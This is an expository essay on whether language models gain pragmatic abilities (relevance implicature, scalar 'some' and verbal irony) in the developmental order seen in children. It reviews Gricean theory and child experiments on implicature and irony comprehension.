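# Does pragmatic competence in language models emerge along a developmental sequence?

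## Three kinds of implied meaning and what a developmental sequence claims

Pragmatic competence is the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond what the words literally say. Children learn to understand simple hints early, "some" in the sense of "not all" later, and irony later still. The question is whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, develop these abilities in the same order when they are made bigger, trained for longer or given more time to work on an answer. If they do, a model's grasp of the earlier abilities would help predict how soon the later ones will follow.

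Relevance implicature, scalar implicature and verbal irony are three kinds of implied meaning. In an example of relevance implicature from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers, "I have to work." Alan understands that she is not going, although she hasn't mentioned the party. A scalar implicature is a step from a weaker word ("some") to the denial of a stronger one ("all"). When someone says "I broke some of the plates", for example, the listener concludes that some plates survived. Wilson and Katsos (2021) presented this sentence to British preschoolers in *Pragmatic, linguistic and cognitive factors in young children's development…*. In verbal irony, a speaker says something she plainly does not believe in order to convey an attitude. In the running example of *Ironic speakers, vigilant hearers* (Mazzarella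 and Pouscoulous, 2023), Nausicaa says to Richard, "The food is really succulent!" after a bad lunch at a restaurant that their friend Diana had recommended.

### Grice's maxims

The standard explanation of all three goes back to the philosopher H. P. Grice (1913–1988), who coined the word "implicature" for a meaning that a speaker conveys without stating it. Grice thought of conversation as joint work. If Jane is helping Kelly build a house, she hands over a hammer and not a tennis racket, enough nails for the job, straight ones, and she doesn't dawdle. Talk runs on the same lines, under a general Cooperative Principle (contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires) and four maxims:

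- Quality: say only what you believe and have grounds for.
- Quantity: be as informative as the purpose requires.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Listeners assume that speakers follow these norms. When a speaker's literal words seem to break one, they look for a further meaning that would be consistent with it.

Speakers can usually take an implicature back. Barb can add "but I might be able to leave early", and the plate-breaker can add "in fact, all of them", and neither has contradicted anything. Van Tiel, in *Approaches to scalar inferences*, a forthcoming handbook chapter, gives a neat contrast: "It is likely to rain; in fact, it is certain" is fine, while "It is likely to rain; in fact, it is impossible" is not, because the second half attacks what the first half literally said. (Cancellability is an imperfect test. Some implicatures resist cancelling,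 and a speaker can also "cancel" one reading of a plain ambiguity.)

Taking "some" to mean "at least one" is a correct literal reading, but most adults go on to the pragmatic reading, "some but not all". A low score on a test of "some" therefore shows how a child or a model interpreted the word on that occasion, but not whether it could have reached the pragmatic reading.

### From the words to the meaning

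Barb's remark does not literally answer Alan's question, so he has to infer her answer. He presumes that she is answering, wonders what work has to do with parties, and uses the ordinary knowledge that a person who is at work is not at a party. He concludes that she is not going to the party. This inference depends heavily on his question. If Alan had asked "What are you going to do today?", he would have understood from the same four words that she was going to work, and inferred nothing about Paul.

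The plates take more. "All" is stronger than "some", since anyone who broke all the plates also broke some. A cooperative speaker who believed the stronger statement would have made it, provided it mattered to the conversation. He didn't make it, so presumably he doesn't believe it. But that falls short of the implicature, because he might not have looked. The listener also has to assume that he knows the facts. With B for "the speaker believes", the argument is:

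1. Not B(all), or he would have said "all".
2. B(all) or B(not all), because he knows which it is.
3. Therefore B(not all).

Van Tiel calls the second line the competence assumption, and it affects what a hearer infers. When Fred asks Gina whether she knows if all athletes smoke, and she answers "Some athletes smoke", Fred gathers that she doesn't know.

In an ad hoc implicature, the alternative comes from the situation rather than from the vocabulary. Suppose someone asks, "What did you take from the fridge?" and the speaker answers, "I took a strawberry." The listener infers that the speaker took only a strawberry, because "a strawberry and an apple" would have been the fuller answer. The listener derives this in the same steps as for "some".

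However, this argument does not specify *which* stronger statements the listener should consider. "Several athletes smoke" is stronger than "Some athletes smoke", so the same reasoning would yield "not several", which practically nobody infers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an unsolved problem for Grice's theory. Reasoning alone is therefore not enough for a learner, who also has to pick up the fact that English speakers contrast "some" with "all".

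Richard ate the same lunch as Nausicaa, so he can tell that what she literally said is plainly false, and he has to reject it. He also has to rule out that she is mistaken, which is easy because he saw her face, and that she is lying. She *would* be lying if she said the same words to Diana to spare her feelings, because she would want Diana not to know the truth. But she wants Richard to know it and expects that he does. Psychologists have usually connected ruling out a lie with theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and other mental states to others, and specifically with its second-order form, which involves thoughts about thoughts ("she knows that I know"). Mazzarella and Pouscoulous find that explanation incomplete. They argue that Richard must also attribute to Nausicaa the judgment, after considering the claim herself, that it is ridiculous.

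Richard still has to work out the point of the remark, which is to convey an attitude, in this case mockery of Diana's recommendation. In Grice's original account, an ironic speaker means roughly the opposite of what she says, but that would only tell Richard that the food is bad, which he already knows. Irony doesn't even require a false statement. After that lunch, the speaker could have made the same point by asking "Did you remember to get their business card?", which is neither true nor false.

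### Counting the steps

Relevance needs a link between remark and question. A scalar inference needs a stronger alternative, a knowledgeable speaker and a denial of that alternative. Irony requires the listener to reject the literal content, rule out both error and lying, and attribute an attitude to the speaker. Given these requirements, one would expect relevance to come first, then "some", then irony, and children roughly follow this order. According to the studies that Wilson and Katsos review, children understand relevance from about three and "some" from about five. They understand irony from about six, although the estimates that *Irony and Perspective-Taking in Children* collects range from three or four to past thirteen. Children's errors also seem to reflect the steps in understanding irony, since by Mazzarella and Pouscoulous's account they tend to take it first for a mistake,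 then for a lie, and only afterwards for irony.

It's a tempting argument, and it settles nothing.

The number of steps each kind of implied meaning requires depends on who lists them. Katsos and Kissine (2025), in *No one-to-one mapping between typologies of pragmatic relations…*, derive "some but not all" in six steps. *Sincere, Deceitful, and Ironic Communicative Acts…* lists four things a child needs for irony: detecting the incongruity, not mistaking it for error, understanding another person's beliefs, and not mistaking it for deception. If fewer steps mean earlier acquisition, irony should come before "some". On a rival grammatical theory, a sentence with "some" can contain a silent counterpart of "only". Van Tiel argues against this theory, but if it is right, the scalar case does not require most of the reasoning about the speaker.

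A deeper problem is that these derivations explain why an interpretation would be reasonable, not how anyone actually reaches it. Katsos and Kissine support this point with card experiments by Katsos, Wilson and colleagues. A speaker asks for "the card with pears". The listener sees four cards, one of which is hidden from the speaker. The hidden card shows only pears, and one of the three cards the speaker can see shows pears and another fruit. A listener who starts from what the speaker knows will hand over the mixed card, while one who jumps straight to "she would have mentioned the other fruit" will hand over the hidden one. English-speaking children aged five to seven overwhelmingly chose the hidden card. They could all pass a standard false-belief test, and they did reasonably well on a control that required only taking the speaker's view, so they were able to take her view but didn't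 do so here. Adults mostly chose the mixed card, but in 20 to 25 percent of responses they also failed to consider what the speaker knew.

Hearers can also take shortcuts in recognizing irony. A marked tone of voice can be enough for them to decide that a speaker doesn't mean what they said, without first considering whether the speaker is mistaken or lying.

Wilson and Katsos tested 71 children, aged from just under three to five, on relevance, ad hoc and scalar inferences in a single picture-choice task. Based on the number of components in each inference, they tentatively expected relevance to come before the other two. Children did about equally well on relevance and ad hoc inferences, but clearly worse on scalar inferences than on ad hoc ones, although those two have the same derivation. The first result is only weak evidence against the idea that inferences with more steps are harder,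 since the relevance items may have required awkward background knowledge. The scalar result is harder to reconcile with that idea, because the length of the derivation can't explain why children struggle with "some". The youngest children also had trouble with "all", which suggests that quantity words are part of the difficulty.

There is even less reason to expect a language model to follow the developmental sequence, because it may have seen "I have to work" used as a refusal thousands of times in its training text. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) leaves open whether models infer something like a speaker's state of mind or rely on statistical cues like this one.

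### Three things that "sequence" can mean

So the order has to be determined by observation, but what to observe depends on the claim. People who say that pragmatic abilities come in a sequence may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the next.

The weakest concerns difficulty at a single moment. Give the same learners all the tests today, and they get more relevance items right than scalar ones, and more scalar ones than ironic ones. To refute this, one needs a fair comparison in which the ranking disappears or reverses, and "fair" is where most of the trouble lies. Janssens, Fabry and Schaeken (2014), in *'Some' Effects of Age, Task, Task Content and Working Memory on Scalar Implicature Processing*, tested Belgian three-year-olds with five boxes, each holding a marble. A puppet announced that some marbles were in the boxes, and the children had to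 say whether this was true. Only 20 percent gave the pragmatic answer, "false". When the puppet instead asked for *some* boxes to contain a marble, 47 percent of those who gave a usable answer took marbles out. Now imagine an irony test on which those children scored 35 percent. Irony would be easier than "some" by the first method and harder by the second. (With "some … not" the formats swapped places, 70 percent for judging and 44 for acting, so one can't simply correct for an easy format. The samples were also tiny, 20 children at most.)

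A stronger claim is that each learner acquires relevance before "some" and "some" before irony. Measuring difficulty at a single point in time can't establish this, because two abilities may start to develop in the same month and one improve faster, or one may start later and overtake the other. The claim would be refuted if many learners passed the supposedly later test while still failing the earlier one, or if two of the abilities reliably appeared together. Checking this requires testing the same learners repeatedly, or at least giving several age groups the same test. Wilson and Katsos warn against the usual substitute, which is to infer an order by combining "relevance at three" from one study with "ad hoc at four" from another. Such studies differ in their tasks, languages and children. Researchers also have to define in advance what counts as having an ability, since a learner who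 guesses will be right half the time with two pictures and a quarter of the time with four.

The strongest claim is dependence, meaning that the later ability requires the earlier one. Order alone doesn't establish this, since children generally walk before they read, but reading doesn't depend on walking. A single well-documented learner who reliably understands irony but doesn't understand relevance implicatures at all would refute the claim that irony builds on relevance. So would an intervention that improves or damages the understanding of relevance without affecting irony. Correlations are suggestive at best. In Wilson and Katsos's data, children who did well on relevance tended to do somewhat better on "some" (a rank correlation of 0.21, after allowing for age and language), but hardly any better on ad hoc inferences (0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero), even though all three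 supposedly depend on seeing what is relevant to the question. Wilson and Katsos rightly want longitudinal studies. Models also allow an experiment that can't be done with children, which is to train a copy on "some" alone and test whether its handling of irony changes.

If one ability depends on another, it cannot emerge first. But an ability can emerge after another without depending on it, so order alone is not evidence of dependence, though it is often treated that way in loose discussions of stages.

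### What stands in for age in a model

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word is (strictly, each next fragment of a word). In pretraining, developers repeatedly adjust the parameters to improve the model's predictions on an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant. Post-training teaches it to do so through fine-tuning on example answers, tuning on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Developers save copies of the model, known as checkpoints, during training. Many recent models also generate text called thinking before they answer, and users can often set its length.

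Researchers can therefore compare models by size, progress through training or length of thinking, and check whether pragmatic abilities appear in the same order as in children.

The obvious stand-in for a model's age is its size, measured in parameters. Hu and colleagues gave seven models, all since surpassed by newer ones, a forced-choice test (the model picks its answer from given options) on seven tasks that included irony and indirect requests. The models with fewer than a billion parameters all did about equally badly, and accuracy jumped above that mark. Size alone doesn't explain the scores, though, because two models with three billion parameters each scored differently. The seven models had also been trained very differently. GPT-2 had only been trained to predict text, four others had been fine-tuned on more than 1,500 tasks each, and the remaining two, both based on OpenAI's InstructGPT,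 had been trained with human feedback. Developers also train small and large models separately, and a small model never grows into a large one, so comparing them doesn't show how a single model develops.

Progress through training is a better fit, because checkpoints from a single run are one learner at successive moments. But a two-year-old hears mostly short sentences about things in front of her, while a model is typically trained on sarcastic forum posts, contracts and nursery rhymes mixed together from the start. The order in which its skills appear may simply reflect how often the text displays them. A post-trained checkpoint is also not just a later stage of the base model, because post-training has a different objective from pretraining and can change how a model interprets "some".

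Length of thinking differs from the other variables because changing it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Giving a model more thinking is like giving an adult more time. Katsos and Kissine describe an experiment in which adults judged whether the recipient of a voicemail would take it as ironic. When hurried, they tended to say yes based on facts that they knew but the recipient didn't. Time pressure affected their answers without changing their stage of development. An effect of thinking length is therefore evidence about how hard an inference is to carry out, but hardly any evidence about when a learner acquires it.

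Model size, amount of training and amount of thinking each differ from age. As a child gets older, the brain grows, experience of speech accumulates and thought gets faster all at once, and no experimenter can hold one constant while the others change. With models this is possible, at least in principle. An experimenter can increase training while keeping size fixed, or increase thinking while keeping training fixed. If models understood the implied meaning of "some" before irony along all three dimensions, the order would probably have something to do with the inferences themselves. If the order appeared only in comparisons between small and large models, differences in their training would be the first explanation to check.

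## Child experiments on relevance and scalar inferences

Psychologists' estimates of when children understand relevance implicatures range from three years old to eight. Wilson and Katsos attribute most of that gap to the tests, because older experiments required children to explain what the speaker meant, while newer ones only ask them to choose a picture. Estimates for "some" vary just as widely. *Complex Inferential Processes Are Needed for Implicature Comprehension* (Mognon, Sprenger and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments in which most five-year-olds interpret "some" as "not all" with one method, and most eleven-year-olds fail to with another. Combining ages from separate experiments can therefore place relevance before "some" (three versus five) or after it (eight versus five).

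Giving all the tests to the same children removes part of this problem. Children differ a lot in how fast they learn any part of language, so two groups of four-year-olds can differ by chance. A child who takes every test brings the same vocabulary and patience to each one. The items for one inference may still be easier for some unrelated reason, and this turns out to matter. However, researchers have rarely tested several inferences in the same children. Most have studied only one kind, usually the inference from "some" to "not all".

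### Relevance, ad hoc and scalar inferences in one storybook

Wilson and Katsos told the children stories about a puppet called Bob. The experimenter read out a line of context and a question, Bob answered in a recorded voice, and the child picked one of two magnetic pictures to put on a story board. In one story, Bob's dad asks what he would like for breakfast. Bob says, "I'll get the milk", and the pictures show cereal and toast. In another, his mum asks what he has packed for school. Bob says, "I packed a hat", and the pictures show a hat alone and a hat with a book. Bob's statement about the broken plates follows a crash in the kitchen. Each kind of inference also had control items, in which the words alone determined the correct picture: "I'd like toast", "I packed a book and a hat", and "I broke all of the plates".

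The children also did a task on word learning by exclusion. Bob says, "I picked a dax", and the pictures show a fork and an unfamiliar object. A child who knows the word "fork" can work out that the dax is the other object. Like an ad hoc inference, this involves ruling out an alternative, and children start doing it in their second year.

All 71 children spoke only English. Each got four inference items and four control items of each kind. The table gives the percentage of correct answers Wilson and Katsos report for the inference items, with the percentage for the control items in parentheses.

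| Age (years;months) | Word learning | Relevance | Ad hoc | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2;8–3;11 (25 children) | 91 (95) | 71 (90) | 79 (89) | 56 (76) |
| 4;0–4;11 (25 children) | 94 (97) | 83 (95) | 98 (98) | 71 (88) |
| 5;0–5;11 (21 children) | 99 (98) | 90 (100) | 100 (100) | 82 (90) |

On "some", the youngest children scored barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing. If a child who misses the inference picks a picture at random, the percentage of items on which she drew the inference is twice her percentage score minus 100. For the youngest group, this gives 12 percent for scalar items, 42 for relevance and 58 for ad hoc. For five-year-olds, it gives 64, 80 and 100. The calculation is crude, but it fits the individual scores, since the most common result among the youngest children was two scalar items right out of four.

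Wilson and Katsos conclude that word learning by exclusion comes first, then relevance and ad hoc inferences together, then scalar inferences. Ad hoc scores were higher than relevance scores at every age, but the difference wasn't statistically reliable (p = 0.10).

The gap between relevance and scalar inferences looks less impressive next to the control items. Three-year-olds scored 19 points lower on the relevance inferences than on the relevance controls, and 20 points lower on the scalar inferences than on the scalar controls. For four-year-olds the drops were 12 and 17 points, and for five-year-olds 10 and 8. So having to draw an inference cost the children about as much in both cases. The scalar items just started from a lower base, because children made mistakes with "all" too. (Scores near 100 have less room to move, but converting them to log odds, which allows for this, doesn't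 help. For three- and four-year-olds, the relevance drop then comes out slightly larger.)

In Wilson and Katsos's regression, children do clearly worst on scalar items. But the regression estimates a single effect of inference type across inference and control items together, so it can't separate trouble with quantity words from trouble with the implicature either. The controls are also an imperfect baseline, since they contain "all" and not "some", and a child might know one word better than the other.

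The items may also have favoured relevance, as Wilson and Katsos acknowledge. A child can get from "I'll get the milk" to cereal just because milk goes with cereal, without considering what Bob means, and most of their relevance items allow this shortcut. They consider one item an exception. Bob is asked which fruit he wants to pick and answers, "I'll get a ladder", and the choice is between an apple and strawberries. The scalar items had the opposite problem. If someone asks what you've done with a pile of plates, the main point is that you broke them, and exactly how many hardly matters, whereas "What have you packed in your bag?" practically calls for a full list. So the relevance scores are probably somewhat too high and the scalar scores somewhat too low.

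### Other evidence on relevance

According to Wilson and Katsos, only Verbuk and Shultz (2010) had previously compared relevance inferences with ad hoc or scalar ones. They tested children on indirect requests and on implicatures about parts and wholes, and found no difference between the two. Wilson and Katsos object that Verbuk and Shultz analysed children aged from five years one month to eight years one month as a single group, counted a picture choice as correct only if the child could explain it, and included a non-verbal condition, which may have changed what the children expected of the speaker.

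The age range seems the most serious of these faults. Five-year-olds in the storybook task already scored 90 percent on relevance and 100 percent on ad hoc inferences, so seven-year-olds would have had little room to do better on one than on the other. Even taken at face value, the result doesn't contradict the later one. An implicature about a part and a whole doesn't need the word "some", so it is closer to the ad hoc inference about Bob's hat than to the scalar one about his plates. Wilson and Katsos also found no reliable difference between relevance and ad hoc inferences.

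There is better evidence that three-year-olds understand relevance at all. Schulze, Grassmann and Tomasello (2013), whose work Wilson and Katsos followed closely in writing their own relevance items, found that they do, and two other groups found the same using picture-matching tasks. In the simplest items from this literature, someone asks whether the child should give the speaker the elephant, and the speaker replies either "I like elephants" or "I don't like elephants". Children can't interpret the reply just by associating words with pictures, because both replies mention elephants and only one means yes. This makes early understanding of relevance more believable than the breakfast item does on its own. But none of these experimenters compared relevance with "some", so their results show that children understand relevance by age three but don't show whether they understand it before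 "some".

### Ad hoc and scalar inferences in American and Italian children

Researchers have compared ad hoc and scalar inferences more thoroughly. In *The Trouble With Quantifiers*, Horowitz, Schneider and Frank (2017) reported four experiments with 209 American children, in which four- to five-year-olds reliably drew ad hoc inferences but not scalar ones. Horowitz and Frank describe the method in detail in an earlier conference paper, *Sources of developmental change in pragmatic inferences about scalar terms*.

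Forty-eight four-year-olds at a nursery school saw three book covers with four pictures each. One cover might show four dogs, another four cats, and another two cats and two birds. The experimenter was thinking of one of the books and gave a single clue. If she said, "On the cover of my book, there are cats", the right answer was the cover with four cats, since she would otherwise have mentioned the birds. If she said, "On the cover of my book, some of the pictures are cats", the right answer was the mixed cover. Both inferences used the same pictures and nearly the same sentence, so the comparison is much better controlled than one between a hat and a pile of plates.

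The children were close to perfect on the ad hoc clues and at chance on the scalar ones. The older four-year-olds even did slightly worse than the younger ones on the scalar clues.

"At chance" is misleading here, though, because most of the children weren't guessing. Individual children tended to be consistently right or consistently wrong. Wilson and Katsos suggest that a child who ignores "some of" hears something like "the pictures are cats", draws the ad hoc inference that there are only cats, and confidently picks the cover with four cats. Her wrong answer would then also be a pragmatic inference, but from only part of the sentence. In the storybook task, a child who ignored the quantity word had no basis for choosing, and Wilson and Katsos found no such split there.

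Horowitz and Frank suspected that the ad hoc clues encouraged this mistake, so they removed them and tested 50 new children aged three to five on quantity words alone. Four-year-olds did better than in the first experiment, but the oldest group, aged four and a half to five, was only marginally above chance on "some" (p = 0.09).

The most informative result came from "none of the pictures are cats", which was meant as an easy control but which many children got wrong. Children who did poorly on "none" also did poorly on "some", with a correlation of 0.47 in the first experiment and 0.52 in the second. In the first experiment, scores on "all" were not related to scores on either word. Understanding "none" requires no implicature, so part of children's difficulty with "some" probably has little to do with implicature. Horowitz and colleagues then measured children's knowledge of quantity words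 separately and found that children who knew the words better also drew more scalar inferences.

In *Scalar and ad-hoc pragmatic inferences in children*, Foppolo, Mazzaggio and colleagues (2020) tested 141 Italian children aged from three years eight months to nine years two months. Each child had to pick out the speaker's bed or birthday cake from four pictures, using clues such as "on my bed there is a teddy bear" and "on my birthday cake, some of the candles are burning". According to their conference abstract, *What's behind some (but not all) implicatures*, the 75 kindergarten children drew 78 percent of the ad hoc inferences and 57 percent of the scalar ones. The whole sample drew 86 and 74 percent, which implies about 96 and 93 percent for the 66 children in primary school. So the gap was wide before age six and nearly gone afterwards. Accuracy on the control sentences was above 94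 percent, so inattention can't explain the gap.

In an earlier study, *Find a friend or a scale mate*, the same group (Foppolo, Panzeri and colleagues) gave 58 preschoolers a similar picture task. The younger half drew the scalar inference 38 percent of the time and the older half 66 percent, while ad hoc scores barely differed (77 and 81 percent). The improvement was therefore specific to "some" rather than general to implied meaning.

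### Why "some" comes late

In *Group Construal and Preschoolers Generation of Scalar Implicatures*, Eliatamby and Prasada (2026) point out that a scalar inference draws on knowledge of which words contrast in strength, what the speaker intends, and what the conversation calls for. A child could lack any of these kinds of knowledge, or could have them all and still struggle to combine them in time, and researchers have defended nearly all of these possibilities.

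Barner, Brooks and Bale (2011) proposed that a child who hears "some" doesn't think of "all". This would explain why ad hoc inferences are easier, because the picture supplies the alternative. Foppolo and colleagues favour this view. They argue that a general pragmatic weakness would affect ad hoc inferences too. Children who were too literal, too forgiving of vague speakers or blind to relevance would also fail to find the bed with the teddy bear. Wilson and Katsos don't think this follows. The pictures for ad hoc items are often simpler, and the context may make the alternative easier to notice, so a general weakness could still hurt scalar inferences more.

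Children do better when someone reminds them of the stronger word. Katsos (2017) notes that they draw the inference from "some" more often when "all" is also present in the experiment. Mognon and colleagues describe an experiment with five-year-olds who had accepted "some" where "all" was true. When the experimenters offered them both sentences and asked which was better, the children chose the one with "all" 95 percent of the time.

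But reminders don't always work. In Horowitz and Frank's experiments, children heard "all" throughout the session and could see every possible cover, yet they did no better in the second half than in the first. Mognon and colleagues also cite a study of recorded speech from five English-speaking children, each of whom was using "some" to convey "not all" by about the age of three ("The puzzle is missing some pieces"). This suggests that four-year-olds should have the contrast too. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the researchers judged that fewer than a fifth of the 2,883 recorded uses might carry the implicature, and a child can say that some pieces are missing without ever having considered "all".

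Horowitz and colleagues attribute children's difficulty with scalar inferences to **weak knowledge of quantity words**. Their main evidence is the link between "some" and "none". The storybook results also fit, because the youngest children got only 76 percent of the "all" items right. But preschoolers have trouble with negation in general, which could by itself make "none" hard. Wilson and Katsos also argue that researchers would have to test other scales, such as "may" and "must", before blaming quantity words.

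The meaning of "weak knowledge" also matters. Huang and Snedeker (2009) tracked children's eye movements as they listened, which didn't require them to judge anything. The children quickly looked away from pictures that "some" ruled out literally, but kept treating "some" as compatible with "all". So they knew its literal meaning and lacked only the upper limit, "not all". If weak knowledge is the problem for children like these, it must be a shaky grasp of how "none", "some" and "all" fit together, which is hard to distinguish from missing alternatives. Wilson and Katsos concede that their own task can't separate a child who hasn't learned that "some" contrasts with "all" from one who has learned it but doesn't think of "all" at the right moment.

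Another possible explanation is that children lose track of the question under discussion, which is the question, spoken or not, that a remark is supposed to answer. Unless the amount matters to that question, a listener has no reason to go from "some" to "not all". According to Katsos, hearing "all" helps children most when they can see that it bears on the question. This is good evidence that relevance plays a part, and it fits the worry about Bob's plates. But four-year-olds scored 83 percent on the relevance items, which they could hardly do by reasoning if they had lost track of what Bob's dad had asked. This suggests that children aren't bad at following questions in general, although they could also have passed those items by associating milk with cereal. It is more plausible that children follow the question but often fail to see that an exact amount is part of the answer.

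A child might know everything needed to draw a scalar inference but be unable to hold "some", "all" and the speaker's reasons in mind at once. Pouscoulous and colleagues (2007) found that children drew more scalar inferences when the task was less demanding, which Katsos cites as support for this processing explanation. Horowitz and colleagues, however, conclude from their own data that some failures come from gaps in word knowledge, not general processing demands. Their four-year-olds had no trouble comparing three covers and ruling out an alternative when the clue was "there are cats".

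The newest evidence on processing comes from a Chinese study, *Neurocognitive Trajectories of Scalar Implicature in Mandarin-Speaking Children* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which used electrode caps to record brain activity from 49 children aged four to six. The children watched animations in which three or all five of a frog's cabbages moved under an elephant. A voice then asked whether all the cabbages were under the elephant, and the reply was that there were some cabbages there. The children pressed a key to judge whether this reply was appropriate.

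Older children were more accurate (p < 0.001). Accuracy did not differ reliably between contexts that made "some" underinformative and those that did not (p = 0.057). But about a fifth of a second after "some", four-year-olds had a larger brain response in the underinformative contexts, in a component that researchers associate with the early direction of attention. A later component, associated with fitting a word's meaning into its context, also varied with the context.

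Cheng and colleagues interpret the early response as a sign of overloaded attention in the youngest children. They may be right, but they inferred the overload from the brain response and didn't measure working memory or attention separately. A larger response could also mean that the four-year-olds noticed something odd in the reply, so the result only weakly supports the processing-limits explanation. The experiment fits less well with the missing-alternatives explanation, because age still made a large difference even though the question included "all" and made it relevant just before the children heard "some".

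Cheng and colleagues also counted how often adults use these words when they talk to children. The Mandarin word for "some", *yixie*, came up about 0.8 times per 1,000 utterances in one collection of recordings, compared with 2.3 for "some" in an English collection. They suggest this is one reason Mandarin-speaking children draw the inference late. This is plausible and would fit Horowitz and colleagues' emphasis on word knowledge. But Cheng and colleagues tested no English-speaking children, so the claim that Mandarin speakers draw the inference later than English speakers depends on comparing separate studies.

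Mognon and colleagues offer another explanation for why children use "some" correctly years before they understand it. To understand the word, a listener has to consider why the speaker didn't choose "all", but a speaker can use it correctly without considering the listener. Foppolo and colleagues' results give this some support, because kindergarten children who did better on theory-of-mind tasks drew more scalar inferences, but not more ad hoc ones. Wilson and Katsos found no such effect in the 58 children for whom they had full data, and only vocabulary and grammar predicted the scores. Their theory-of-mind measure ran only from zero to three, however, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

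Incomplete knowledge of the quantity words, including how they contrast, explains more of these findings than the other explanations do, though none explains everything. It accounts for why the ad hoc inference is easy with the same pictures, why performance on "none" goes with performance on "some", and why three-year-olds have trouble with "all". If it is the main cause, children's delay reflects their vocabulary more than the difficulty of the inference. A language model is trained on far more uses of "some" and "all" than any five-year-old has heard, so there would be little reason to expect the same delay in a model.

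### How far the order is established

British, American and Italian children make ad hoc inferences before scalar ones with "some". Three research groups found this using different pictures and sentences, mostly in children between three and six. In the Italian sample, the gap had almost closed in primary school. Of the orders discussed here, this one is the safest to use in a comparison with language models.

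The evidence that children understand relevance inferences before scalar inferences from "some" is much weaker. It comes from a single direct comparison, the storybook task, in English-speaking children under six. The gap in favor of relevance on the inference items was 15 percentage points in the youngest group, 12 at four and 8 at five. The direction of the gap is probably right, because other researchers have also found that three-year-olds understand relevance, and few have found that they do well with "some". However, its size depends on items that a child could partly solve by association, and on quantity words that the children hadn't fully learned. The comparison supports a ranking by difficulty at each age, but it can't show that any individual child acquired relevance first, because Wilson and Katsos tested different children at three, four and five.

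The order in which children acquire relevance implicatures and the scalar implicature of "some" is still an open question for other languages. The Italian and Mandarin experiments didn't test relevance implicatures. *Comprehension of Generalized Conversational Implicatures by Children* (Pastor-Cerezuela, Tordera Yllescas and colleagues, 2018), a Spanish study of 66 schoolchildren aged six to thirteen, didn't either. It compared scalar implicatures with two other kinds that listeners draw by default. There is some reason to expect differences between languages, since Wilson and Katsos note that even the age at which children make ad hoc inferences may vary considerably.

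## Child experiments on irony

Estimates of when children begin to understand irony vary widely around age six. *Irony and Perspective-Taking in Children*, by Franziska Köder and Ingrid Lossius Falkum, cites two groups that reported the first signs of understanding at three or four, two others that found eight-year-olds did poorly, and Demorest and colleagues (1984), who found poor comprehension even at thirteen.

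Part of the spread comes from how researchers define irony. Some include exaggeration, understatement and rhetorical questions, which children may well find easier than Nausicaa's praise of a bad lunch. More of it probably comes from what the experimenter asks. A child can tell how an ironic speaker feels without knowing what the speaker meant, or know what the speaker meant without being able to explain why she put it that way.

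### Three questions about one remark

In *The Development of Mandarin-Speaking Children's Comprehension of Irony*, Zhao, Jiang and Gai (2026) asked the same 168 children in Changchun, China, all three questions. The children watched illustrated stories with recorded voices. In the two ironic stories, Xiaohong builds a tall house out of blocks, and it collapses when Xiaoming adds one more. Xiaohong then says "You did a great job" in one version and "Thank you very much" in the other. The experimenter asked whether Xiaohong was satisfied with Xiaoming, whether she was praising or criticizing him, and why she said what she said. The scoring of explanations was lenient, counting "She is very angry" as a good explanation along with "She is saying the opposite".

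The table gives the percentage of acceptable answers, with both stories combined.

| Age group | Is she satisfied? | Praise or criticism? | Why did she say it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (48 children) | 59 | 42 | 2 |
| 7 (48 children) | 52 | 44 | 19 |
| 8 (48 children) | 75 | 59 | 16 |
| 10 (24 children) | 85 | 83 | 40 |

If we say that an age group has acquired irony once three quarters of its answers are correct, the age of acquisition is eight on the first question, ten on the second and after ten on the third, even though the children and the remark are the same for all three. University students answered everything correctly, so the stories were clear enough.

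The first two questions had two possible answers each, so 42 percent looks like guessing. It probably isn't. Across the whole sample, 149 of the 168 children gave the same answer about praise or criticism in both stories, and only about half would have done so by tossing a coin. Most children seem to have settled on one interpretation and stuck to it. (The stories were nearly identical, though, so some children may just have repeated themselves.)

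In 177 of 179 cases, children who recognized the criticism also recognized the dissatisfaction. Zhao and colleagues treat this as a sign that detecting the attitude is the more basic ability. I would be careful with that inference, because a child can answer the question about satisfaction without understanding irony, since anyone whose block house has just collapsed is likely to be unhappy. Surprisingly many six- and seven-year-olds said that Xiaohong was satisfied, which means they gave her words more weight than the collapsed house.

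English-speaking children show a similar gap between noticing irony and explaining it. *The Mind Behind the Message* (Peterson, Wellman and Slaughter, 2012) describes an experiment by Filippova and Astington (2008) in which many seven-year-olds knew that an ironic remark wasn't literally true but missed the speaker's attitude. Even at nine, only 25 percent could say that the speaker was teasing, joking or being sarcastic.

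### What children choose and where they look

Young children find it hard to explain their answers, so Köder and Falkum didn't ask them to. They told illustrated stories to 183 Norwegian-speaking children aged three to eight. In one story, a mother tells Emil to tidy his room, and he either does or doesn't. She then praises him sincerely, criticizes him literally, or says ironically, "That's great! You have really tidied up!" The children were asked whether the mother was happy or angry inside, and could answer by pointing at one of two emoticons. A camera tracked their eyes during the task.

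Every age group did well on the literal remarks. Three-year-olds scored below chance on the ironic ones because they tended to choose the happy face, while four- and five-year-olds were at chance. Children aged six and older mostly chose the angry face, and seven- and eight-year-olds scored close to adult level.

However, even the three- to five-year-olds looked at the angry face more while listening to an ironic remark than while listening to sincere praise in the same words. This difference disappeared around the end of the sentence. Köder and Falkum conclude that these children are sensitive to the context or the tone of voice, and so aren't naively mistaking irony for sincere praise, but that they settle on the literal meaning once they have heard the whole sentence.

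This pattern could also arise without any sensitivity to irony. Sincere praise always followed a tidy room and irony always followed a messy one, so a child who sees the mess might expect an angry mother and look at the angry face, then change her mind when she hears "great". Consistent with this, the younger children's looks during irony were indistinguishable from their looks during a literal scolding until the sentence ended. Separating the two interpretations would require measuring where children look when the room is a mess and the mother says something neutral.

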